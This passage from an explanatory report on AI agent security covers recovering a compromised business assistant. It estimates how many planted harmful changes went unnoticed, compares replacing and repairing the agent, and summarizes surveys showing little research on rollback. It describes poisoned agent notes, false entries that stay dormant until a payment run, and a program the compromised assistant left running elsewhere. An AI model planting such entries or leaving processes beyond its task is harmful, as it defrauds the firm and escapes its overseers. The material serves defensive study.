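If two people search these records independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many harmful changes both have missed. Suppose one finds 8 harmful changes, the other finds 6, and 4 are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found 10, so they have probably missed about two. The estimate is likely to be too low, because a well-hidden change is hard for both of them to find.

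The firm can avoid part of the search by replacing the assistant instead of repairing it. It would set up a new one with empty notes and new credentials, revoke the old credentials, and copy supplier details from the register. This removes any changes inside the old assistant, even those nobody noticed, but the firm loses whatever useful information was in the notes. Replacing the assistant also does not remove a false entry from a colleague's agent, or stop a program that the old assistant left running on another computer.

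A week without incident after the repair is weak evidence that it worked, because a planted entry can stay inactive until the next month-end payment. Chen and colleagues argue that tests should continue after an agent resumes work, because blocking an attack can leave its cause in place. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied support this concern. A problem was flagged in 31% of them, but no response removed the faulty state.

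### How little research covers recovery

Research on agent security pays far more attention to preventing attacks than to repairing the damage. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in their review:

| Kind of control | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | 2 | 0.4% |

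Truong-Le and colleagues also identified 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. The safeguard had been tested against the attack in only 278 of these. They judged the protection strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

The survey by Ding and colleagues shows a similar imbalance. Of 435 works on agents with stored state, 269 deal with retrieving information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Some of those 27 only reverse changes to the agent's own memory, so fewer than 27 could help recover a payment.

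These counts don't measure how well firms recover in practice. Backups, payment recalls and incident-response plans existed long before AI agents, so a review of attacks on agents will miss most of them. A count also gives a minor filter the same weight as a complete recovery system, and an untested safeguard may still work.

The smallest numbers are the least certain. Truong-Le and colleagues' coders often disagreed about the kind of control, so reclassifying two or three safeguards could double the recovery total. Two coders who checked a sample for Ding and colleagues agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. Errors of this size would not close the gap between 247 preventive safeguards and 16 corrective or recovery ones. A more serious problem is that, according to Ding and colleagues, none of the 27 works on rollback reports how often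 recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what it costs.
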